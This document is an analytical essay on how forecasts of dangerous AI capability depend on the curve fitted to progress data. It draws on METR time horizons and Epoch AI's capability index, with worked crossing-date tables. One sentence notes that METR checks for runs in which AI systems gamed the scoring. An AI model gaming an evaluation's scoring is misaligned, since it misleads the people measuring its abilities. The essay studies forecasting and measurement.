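# Which AI risk arguments survive a change in the shape of the progress curve

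## How a forecast depends on the curve behind it

Researchers have given many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm on a very large scale. People might misuse AI systems to break into computer networks or design pathogens. The systems themselves might pursue goals that their developers never intended, or take over so much work and so many decisions that people slowly lose their influence. Most of these arguments include a forecast that AI will be able to do something dangerous within a certain number of years, based on how fast it has been improving.

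To make a forecast of this kind, a forecaster chooses a measure of capability, collects past readings, fits a curve to them and extends it into the future. Statisticians call the type of curve, such as exponential or logistic, its functional form. Two forecasters who agree on every past reading can still predict dates years apart for the same event, or disagree about whether it will happen at all, because they chose different forms.

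The time horizon, a much-quoted measure, is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it using mostly software tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is. The AI system typically finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

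### Trend claims and threshold claims

A trend claim extends a measured rate of progress to predict what will happen by a given date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced time horizons, found that the horizon of the best AI systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This finding about the past becomes a trend claim when someone adds that the doubling will continue, so that AI systems will finish month-long tasks by a particular year.

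A threshold claim is that something becomes possible or likely once a capability passes a stated level, whenever that happens. An example is the claim that an AI system that can finish a year-long engineering project unaided could do most of the work of a software company. This claim includes no date, so no doubling time could confirm or refute it. Evidence about software companies and about what the capability measure leaves out does bear on it. METR uses evidence of the second kind to reject the claim that an eight-hour horizon means AI can automate all jobs. The test tasks are cleaner than real work and come mainly from software-related fields, and the human comparison is someone new to the project.

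Most risk arguments combine a threshold with a trend. If harm is possible above capability level c, and capability will reach c by date T, then harm is possible by T. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) recounts a well-known forecast with the same structure, made by Ray Kurzweil in 1999. Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^16 operations per second (the threshold) and used Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips (the trend), to predict human-level AI in 2029. Either could be wrong on its own, so a critic of the forecast should say which one they dispute.

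Erdil thinks forecasters rely too much on extrapolating trends. He thinks extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level. For tasks they cannot do at all, there is no trend to extrapolate, so he would instead estimate how hard the task is, using the human brain as proof that a solution exists. This matters for risk arguments because many of the dangerous abilities they describe were ones that no system had at the time of writing. Forecasters then have to use the trend in a related skill instead, which assumes that the dangerous ability will appear once the related skill passes some threshold.

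### Six curves

Today's level of capability is h0, the level t months from now is h(t), and the threshold is c. The crossing date is the date a curve reaches c.

| Curve | Level after t months | Months until it reaches c |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, gaining b per month | h0 + b·t | (c − h0)/b |
| Exponential, doubling time D | h0·2^(t/D) | D·log2(c/h0) |
| Superexponential, each doubling shorter than the last by a fraction s | h0·2^n, with n = ln(1 − s·t/D)/ln(1 − s) | (D/s)·[1 − (1 − s)^m], with m = log2(c/h0) |
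| Logistic, ceiling K, early growth rate r | K/[1 + ((K − h0)/h0)·e^(−r·t)] | (1/r)·ln[c(K − h0)/(h0(K − c))], only if K > c |
| Piecewise, doubling time D1 until month B and D2 afterwards | h0·2^(t/D1), then h(B)·2^((t − B)/D2) | B + D2·[log2(c/h0) − B/D1], if c lies beyond the break |
| Stalled | h0 | already there if c ≤ h0, otherwise never |

The linear curve adds the same amount every month, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. To show how a linear forecast can go wrong, Erdil cites the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2012 asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Hanson assumed progress would continue at that rate and estimated that reaching human level would take a century or more.

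An exponential curve has a constant doubling time, so it is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value instead of adding to it. A superexponential curve bends upwards even on that axis because its doubling time keeps getting shorter. Some superexponential curves reach infinity at a finite date, though they shouldn't be taken literally all the way to that date. For example, if the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months.

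The logistic curve is S-shaped. It grows almost exponentially at first, is steepest at half its ceiling, and then flattens towards that ceiling.

A piecewise curve changes its growth rate at one or more break points. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a future in which the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.5 months, then returns to seven by the end of 2026. The stalled curve is flat, with frontier capability staying at today's level, though millions more people could still start using existing systems.

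### Working out the crossing date

On an exponential curve, getting from h0 to c takes log2(c/h0) doublings of D months each, so t = D·log2(c/h0).

For the logistic, setting h(t) equal to c and rearranging gives e^(−r·t) = h0(K − c)/[c(K − h0)]. Taking logarithms of both sides yields the formula in the table. The early growth rate r corresponds to a doubling time of D = ln 2/r. If K is at or below c, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so its logarithm is undefined and there is no crossing date.

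METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to Faisal's account of it in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best systems now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of those tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures give h0 = 40 hours and D = 3.6 months. The threshold used here, 2,000 hours or about a working year, is only for illustration and doesn't mark the start of any particular danger.

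| Curve from 40 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 10% shorter | 16 |
| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | 20 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 20,000 hours | 21 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 4,000 hours | 24 |
| Piecewise, 3.6-month doublings for a year, then 7.2-month | 29 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 2,100 hours | 36 |
| Exponential at half speed, doubling every 7.2 months | 41 |
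| Linear, at today's gain of 7.7 hours a month | 255 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 1,900 hours | never |
| Stalled | never |

Where the ceiling lies relative to the threshold matters far more than whether the curve is logistic. All four logistic curves in the table flatten, so a critic who says that "no exponential lasts for ever" is right about every one of them. With a ceiling at ten times the threshold, however, the flattening delays the crossing by only a little over two weeks, and with a ceiling at twice the threshold, by less than four months. With a ceiling of 2,100 hours the wait is three years, but if the ceiling is 1,900 hours, less than 10% lower, the curve never reaches the threshold.

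The logistic curve crosses c later than the exponential does, by D·log2[(K − h0)/(K − c)]. When K is much larger than c, the fraction is close to 1 and the delay is close to zero. As K falls towards c, the denominator approaches zero and the delay grows without limit. Anyone using the S-shape against a risk argument therefore has to show why the ceiling would be low, not just that there is one. Someone defending the argument can accept that growth will end, as long as the ceiling is comfortably above c.

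Slower growth can delay a forecast date more than a ceiling does. The half-speed exponential, which has no ceiling, crosses the threshold later than the logistic whose ceiling is barely above it.

In this formula, an error in the starting horizon h0 moves the crossing date by a fixed number of months, however distant the threshold, while an error in the doubling time D changes the entire wait proportionally. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer, therefore advises policymakers to watch the slope and not to worry whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. At a 3.6-month doubling time, that difference moves the crossing date by about six weeks.

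ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the 2,000-hour example, the factor of 2.3 would shift the forecast date by about four months and a 10% change in doubling time by about two, both far less than the 20 months that a fall to half speed would add. For a threshold this near, uncertainty about the level matters more than uncertainty about the slope, so the advice to watch only the slope goes a bit too far. The two errors would shift the date equally at a threshold twelve doublings away, and beyond that the slope error would matter more.

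### Why early data cannot pick the curve

One way to choose a curve is to fit each candidate to the data and keep the best, which METR has partly done. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fit the time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR considers a logistic a poor fit because it has seen no sign of slowing. It also warns that the early part of a logistic looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

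In the 40-hour example, the exponential reaches 403 hours after one year. The logistic curves reach 370 hours with a ceiling of 4,000, 344 with a ceiling of 2,100 and 338 with a ceiling of 1,900. The last two differ by less than 2%, but only the one with the higher ceiling ever crosses the threshold, two years later. An exponential with a doubling time 10% longer, the most that ErnestScribbler's variations allow, would reach 327 hours, below all of them. A year of new readings could therefore fit a slightly slower exponential and a curve that never reaches the threshold equally well.

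When progress speeds up, it is also hard to tell which curve describes it best. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, compared eight candidate curves on four measures of capability, scoring each curve by how well it predicted readings that had not been used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best description there was two straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one, two to three times steeper, for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But on any single measure several other accelerating curves also did well, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. On the fourth measure, a single straight line scored best.

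The exponential is still a reasonable choice for the next few months, because all the candidate curves give nearly the same forecast over that period. For the next few years, the choice among them has to depend on what drives the progress and how long those drivers can last, rather than on how well each curve fits the data.

### The same progress on different scales

The shape of a progress curve also depends on the scale used to measure progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It drew on nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The index is meant to compare systems over long periods, because any single benchmark soon becomes too easy to tell the newest models apart.

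The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α (this D has nothing to do with the doubling time), and assumes that

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The slope (α) sets how quickly scores rise around that point. A model has to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, and about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning problems. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together. The calculation uses no release dates or computing power figures, so any trend over time comes from the scores, not from an assumption about growth.

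The scale has no maximum, and its numbers are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described this score in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

The best ECI scores lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against time, or on two straight lines with a kink between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, reports a steady gain of 0.55 a year in unscaled units. A search for a break found one in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69. Time horizons over the same period curve steeply upwards. Only the time-horizon graph looks alarming, yet people cite both as pictures of AI progress in general.

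They are very nearly the same picture. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon, with a fit (R²) of 0.85 where 1 would be perfect. Their conversion, in minutes, is

time horizon = e^(3.69·C − 4.58).

GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on their scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula converts these to about four minutes and about three hours, though METR's own figure for GPT-5 is 2 hours and 17 minutes. An increase of 1.05 in capability therefore multiplies the time by 48. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 multiplies it by 50, so on the ECI that step is about as long as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, provided that the conversion still holds at such long times.

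Scores on a single benchmark follow a third shape of curve. The table below assumes steady progress in steps of ten ECI points. It uses Epoch AI's fitted values for ARC-AGI and its rough rule, from the launch of the index, that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon.

| ECI | Time horizon, as a multiple of the first | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 | 4% |
| 140 | 4 | 25% |
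| 150 | 16 | 72% |
| 160 | 64 | 96% |
| 170 | 256 | 99% |

The columns show the same models improving linearly, exponentially and along an S-curve that has reached its ceiling. The S-curve in the right-hand column has flattened because the benchmark has no hard questions left, so someone who saw only that column could wrongly conclude that progress had stopped.

Changing the scale on which AI progress is measured does not change the date when it crosses a threshold, provided the change preserves order, so that a higher reading on the old scale always gives a higher reading on the new one. If h(t) is the reading at time t, c is the threshold and g is the change of scale, then h(t) reaches c at exactly the moment when g(h(t)) reaches g(c). Likewise, a ceiling that lies below the threshold on one scale lies below it on every such scale. A threshold claim therefore does not require settling whether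 AI progress is "really" exponential.

A trend claim is more sensitive to the choice of curve, because forecasters usually draw straight lines, and a straight line represents different growth on different scales. At today's pace, the example crosses 2,000 hours in 21 years if the line is drawn in hours, but in 20 months if it is drawn in the logarithm of hours. Epoch AI's comparison is easy to misread for the same reason. One of its eight candidates is an exponential, but it describes the logarithm of the time horizons, so it means double-exponential growth in the hours themselves.

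Neither scale is clearly the right one. Epoch AI suggests that a jump of ten ECI points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shape apart from its position and steepness, and a different assumed shape would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. Hours are a familiar unit, but on an exponential every doubling adds as many hours as all the progress before it. If ability were proportional to hours, each doubling would be as great an advance as the whole earlier history of computing, and few people would say that about a few months of new releases.

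Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how the time a task takes a person relates to its difficulty for AI systems. METR had assumed that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, estimating the relationship from the data instead. The straight line fit well over most of the range, but difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for the AI systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

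They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they worry that difficulty may not convert to hours in the same way for longer tasks, where new flat or steep stretches may appear. If difficulty rose steeply with task length between 40 and 2,000 hours, AI systems could keep mastering harder problems at the same pace while the doubling time in hours lengthened. METR's chart would then show a piecewise curve. This would delay the crossing date, as a slowdown in research would.

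### Four curves and three verdicts

We can test a risk argument against the shape of progress by first finding the level c that its conclusion needs, along with any date or speed it names. We then check whether the conclusion still holds on each of four curves.

On the continued exponential, time horizons keep their present doubling time, which corresponds to steady gains on the ECI. The logistic curve's ceiling may be above or below c, so the argument has to be tested in both cases. The piecewise curve changes pace at a break, most simply by dropping to half speed. The stalled curve stays at today's level permanently. A superexponential curve needs no separate test because it reaches every threshold the exponential reaches, only sooner. An argument that depends on shortening doubling times will already run into difficulty on the exponential. A curve that is linear in hours acts as an extreme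 slowdown.

There are three possible verdicts for each curve.

- **Holds:** the conclusion stands as it is. This is the verdict on the stalled curve when AI systems have already passed c.
- **Holds with a changed date:** capability still reaches c, but sooner or later than the argument says, and the harm does not depend on the date.
- **Fails:** the curve never reaches c, or it contradicts a date or speed that the conclusion cannot do without.

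The verdict applies to an argument's whole conclusion, not just its threshold claim. The claim "If AI passes c, harm becomes possible" can be true even on a curve that never reaches c, so an argument gets the verdict "holds" only if capability reaches c.

Speed needs separate treatment because some arguments depend on people having too little time to react between a first warning and a later danger. On an exponential with doubling time D, the gap between two thresholds c1 and c2 is D·log2(c2/c1), which does not depend on today's level. In the example, going from 200 hours to 2,000 takes 12 months. It takes 24 months at half speed and 27 on the logistic with a ceiling of 2,100 hours. An argument that needs the gap to be under 18 months therefore fails on both slower curves, even though both cross the two thresholds.

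## METR's time horizons and the dates read off them

The worked example's 40-hour horizon and 3.6-month doubling time come from METR's time-horizon method. METR times people on a set of tasks, uses those times to convert each AI system's successes and failures into a single task length, and draws a straight line through the logarithms of the lengths. What goes into each step affects how far ahead anyone can trust the line.

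### From test results to a time horizon

Version 1.1 of METR's task suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark all of them. A typical task is to write a function or train a classifier. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest take more than 20 hours. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work, so METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

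METR first measures how long the tasks take people. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR has no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

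Next, each AI system attempts every task several times, and METR's staff check for runs in which it gamed the scoring. For each system, METR then fits the curve

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are the two numbers to be found. When t equals h the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve, but it runs over task length and not over calendar time. METR would fit it to a system's results whether AI progress was speeding up or had stopped, so its S-shape has no bearing on whether progress will level off.

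Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate, such as h·(1/4)^(1/β) for 80%. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which imply a β of roughly 0.6. With those values, the curve predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks, 82% on one-hour tasks and 33% on 40-hour tasks. Success therefore declines gradually with task length, and systems fail many tasks well below their 50% horizon. Their failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

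The same formula would put the 99% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 20 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

In the last step, METR takes the systems that set a record when they came out, plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line to estimate the trend. The slope gives the doubling time. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than a product of the method.

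### How seven months became 3.6

Time horizons doubled every seven months in the original 2025 paper, a rate that multiplies them by 3.3 each year. METR noted at the time that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that only six data points supported this. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

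In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the suite, which added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. The doubling time for recent models was then about four months. According to Faisal, the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues lowered it to about 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2019 to March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
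| ryan_greenblatt, for 2024 | 6.1 months | 3.9 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, for 2025 up to August | 4.4 months | 6.5 times |
| Version 1.1 of the suite | about 4 months | 8 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The table makes the acceleration look smoother than the evidence supports. The seven-month figure averages over six years, including the slow early ones, while the version 1.1 figure covers only recent models. Progress since 2024 has clearly been faster than the long-run average. It is much less certain that progress sped up again during 2026, because the drop in doubling time from four months to 3.6 is only 10%, and ErnestScribbler could change the estimate by nearly that much by treating the human times differently.

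In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. That month, Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after its predecessor came out, and by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

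She seems to have been right about that. METR's November figure of about a working week is already at the top of the range she gave for the end of December. Going from five hours in November 2025 to 40 hours a year later takes three doublings, or one every four months. METR changed its tasks in between, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. Still, extrapolating the version 1.1 trend would have worked well over that year, whereas the long-run average of one doubling every seven months would have given about 16 hours, less than half of METR's figure.

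### Tasks that need judgment

All these figures are for tasks with a definite right answer. In the November update, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, chosen because they resemble the less tidy parts of AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

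METR had seen the same weakness in its earlier checks of unreleased models. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. But on a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

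A likely cause is the way developers train these systems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer at once, as it can in code and mathematics. It works less well for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

Models are improving at judgment tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier had been clearly below it. But two grades a year apart don't give a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Anyone applying the 3.6-month doubling time to a threshold such as "chooses research projects as well as a senior scientist" would therefore first have to show that this ability improves as fast as coding ability. Naam (2026),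 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also argues that data from inside AI companies suggest far shorter horizons on real work.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

Even for tasks with clear answers, the newest horizons are the least certain. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Version 1.1 added longer tasks, but none above 30 hours. Only 19 of its tasks took more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least once. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for the model's 12-hour horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the present rate.

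In May 2026, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR could not use its 38 hardest tasks to set an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do. The longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues address this problem, but the update's title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

When there are few long tasks, the estimated horizon depends more on the shape of the fitted curve. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. A steep logistic curve puts the probability of success on very easy tasks close to 100%, so a few careless failures on them make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length,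 and there were no tasks above 30 hours on which failures could have lowered the estimate.

A few tasks can change the result just as much. When METR left out the tasks it has made public, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%. Most of the drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high RE-Bench scores legitimate. The model seems to be unusually good at that kind of problem.

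The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The largest values in a noisy list tend to be exaggerated, so some of METR's longest tasks are probably shorter than labeled. To gauge the effect, METR added extra noise to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the 12-hour horizon by about a third, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

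The next table converts these changes into delays, assuming that the doubling time stays at 3.6 months.

| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon | Delay to any later crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 11 h 59 min | none |
| Success on every task under 15 minutes | 9 h | 1.5 months |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 2.3 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 2.7 months |
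| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 4.2 months |

Some of these corrections would also affect the slope. The noise adjustment made little difference to the 50% horizons of models older than Claude Opus 4.5, so it lowers only the right-hand end of the line and lengthens the doubling time a little. But ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raises horizons by 28% to 47%. He also suggests that stronger professionals may have taken on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and lead METR to understate recent growth. He could not test this without more data from METR.

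The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the specific hour values. Nguyen and Fithian estimated an ability score for each system on an arbitrary scale, without converting it to human time. After a simple rescaling, their scores were almost identical to the logarithms of the horizons they got from a version of METR's method. So the straight line on METR's chart seems to reflect a real and steady gain in ability at software tasks, even if a horizon reported as 12 hours could easily be seven.

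### Testing curves on results they have not seen

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared how well eight curves predicted later results from earlier ones. For time horizons, it first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and predicted all later results. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this through the data. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cut-off.

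Epoch AI ran the test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index it built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML. Progress had sped up on the first three. For each of those, the best-performing pair of lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, also had a one-off jump between them.

Epoch AI tested how secure the ranking was by dropping observations, one at a time or in blocks, and checking whether a different curve ranked first. On each measure, several curves that bend upwards ranked close to the best one, which is why the growth rate is uncertain. These curves are hard to tell apart over a six-month test, but their long-run forecasts are very different. The pair of lines gives constant growth after the switch to reasoning models, which in hours means a fixed doubling time. A hyperbola, another candidate, gives growth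 without limit within a few years.

A single line fit the WeirdML results best, and this exception may show where the speed-up on the other three measures came from. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easiest. Epoch AI warns that work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a break in that trend.

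The study also cannot settle whether growth is exponential or logistic, because none of the eight curves has a ceiling. It is good evidence that progress on checkable tasks sped up in 2024, and it supports using recent trends to forecast six months to a year ahead.

### Near dates and far dates

The LessWrong post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* extends several curves much further. It reanalyses the version 1.1 data up to GPT-5.2, a model from the end of 2025, with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for every quantity instead of one best estimate. METR's approach treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, whereas the reanalysis lets their difficulty vary and estimates it together with the ability of the AI systems.

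The author then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon, gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate. A quadratic and a power law both bent upwards, and the fourth curve was S-shaped, with a ceiling. All four fitted the data about equally well. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data barely changed his starting assumption about that date.

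The resulting forecasts for a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
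| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The 125-year horizon is included because it is one possible threshold for the Automated Coder, a milestone defined by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At that milestone, a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Among the three curves without a ceiling, the average dates are ten months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon.

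Comparing these dates with the November 2026 measurements requires knowing whether "one month" means a working month, about 167 hours, or a calendar month, about 730. The dates in the table fit the calendar month better. If the time horizon starts at Claude Opus 4.5's five hours in November 2025 and doubles every 4.3 months, it reaches 167 hours in September 2027 and 730 hours in the middle of 2028. The second date is much nearer to the linear forecast. A reader who took "one month" to mean a month of someone's work would expect this milestone about nine months too late at that pace.

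Counting back from September 2028 along the linear curve gives about 21 hours for November 2026. A quadratic drawn through its two average dates and the five hours of Claude Opus 4.5 gives between 40 and 50. METR's estimate of a working week, about 40 hours, is at the lower end of that range, so the first year of new data fits the accelerating curves slightly better. But METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, and a range of 20 to 80 hours includes both forecasts.

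The saturating curve fit past data as well as the other curves did, so its forecast that the time horizon will "almost never" reach a calendar month is harder to dismiss than it sounds. However, its ceiling could change a lot with the next few measurements. The frontier is at 40 hours, a little over four doublings short of a month, so the forecast can be right only if progress stops before the horizon gets there.

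Running the curves forward again from November 2026, with 40 hours and a 3.6-month doubling time, shows how the gap between them opens up.

| Curve from 40 hours | Working month (167 hours) | Calendar month (730 hours) | 125 calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 10% shorter | June 2027 | December 2027 | March 2029 |
| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | July 2027 | February 2028 | April 2031 |
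| Logistic with a ceiling of 4,000 hours | July 2027 | March 2028 | never |
| Exponential at half speed | February 2028 | May 2029 | September 2035 |

For software tasks that take a person a working month, the first three curves give dates within a few weeks of each other, and an immediate fall to half speed would add only seven months. A prediction that AI systems will complete such tasks half the time by early 2028 therefore depends little on which of the four curves is right, though it does assume that progress won't first stall or hit a very low ceiling. For tasks that take 125 years, the date could be anywhere from 2029 to 2035, or never, depending almost entirely on the curve.

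The near dates depend at least as much on the success rate required for a system to count as able to do a task. In the reanalysis, raising that rate from 50% to 80% on a randomly chosen task moved the linear forecast for a one-month horizon from September 2028 to October 2030, a delay more than twice as long as the gap between the curves. The exact size of the delay is disputed. The author first argued that METR's published 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because METR considered only tasks of average difficulty for their length. METR's Thomas Kwa replied that its method already comes closer to covering all tasks of a given length, and the author withdrew his description of the method. A statistician who works with METR built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons for recent systems that were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had counted errors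 in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

Anyone who predicts a date for the 125-year horizon has to justify their choice of curve on grounds other than METR's chart. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) rely on AI speeding up its own development. They moved their forecasts to 2027 after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had in the past.

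## The case that AI progress is levelling off

METR's chart cannot show which curve progress will follow, and this weakens forecasts of a plateau as much as forecasts of endless growth. The claim that AI progress will soon flatten also extrapolates from a trend, so anyone who makes it should predict results that were not used to fit the curve and give a reason besides the fit to expect a ceiling.

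### A logistic curve through 15 models

Ge, Bastani and Bastani, of the University of Pennsylvania, made such a forecast in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where the gain per month stops growing and starts to shrink, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. METR had also tried a logistic curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

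So two fits to much the same kind of data gave different turning points, one years away and one already past. METR's warning about estimating a ceiling from early data applies to both.

Ge and colleagues compare curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between a curve and the data points. The error is 27.37 for their logistic curve and 339.93 for METR's exponential. These figures must be in squared minutes, because in squared hours even the logistic's typical error, about 5 hours, would be longer than any horizon in the data. The typical error is therefore about 5 minutes for the logistic and 18 minutes for the exponential.

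When a curve's errors are measured in minutes, their total depends almost entirely on the newest models. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes, so a curve that misses it by 10% adds about 188 to the sum of squared errors. A curve that puts GPT-4 at eight minutes instead of four adds only 16. GPT-2 could manage only tasks of a few seconds, so a curve could put its horizon at a thousandth of a second and add almost nothing. METR's line instead minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which would make the miss on GPT-4 count about 50 times as much as the miss on GPT-5. In minutes, the METR line's average squared error of 339.93 adds up to about 5,100 over 15 models, and a single miss of 71 minutes on one recent model could account for all of it.

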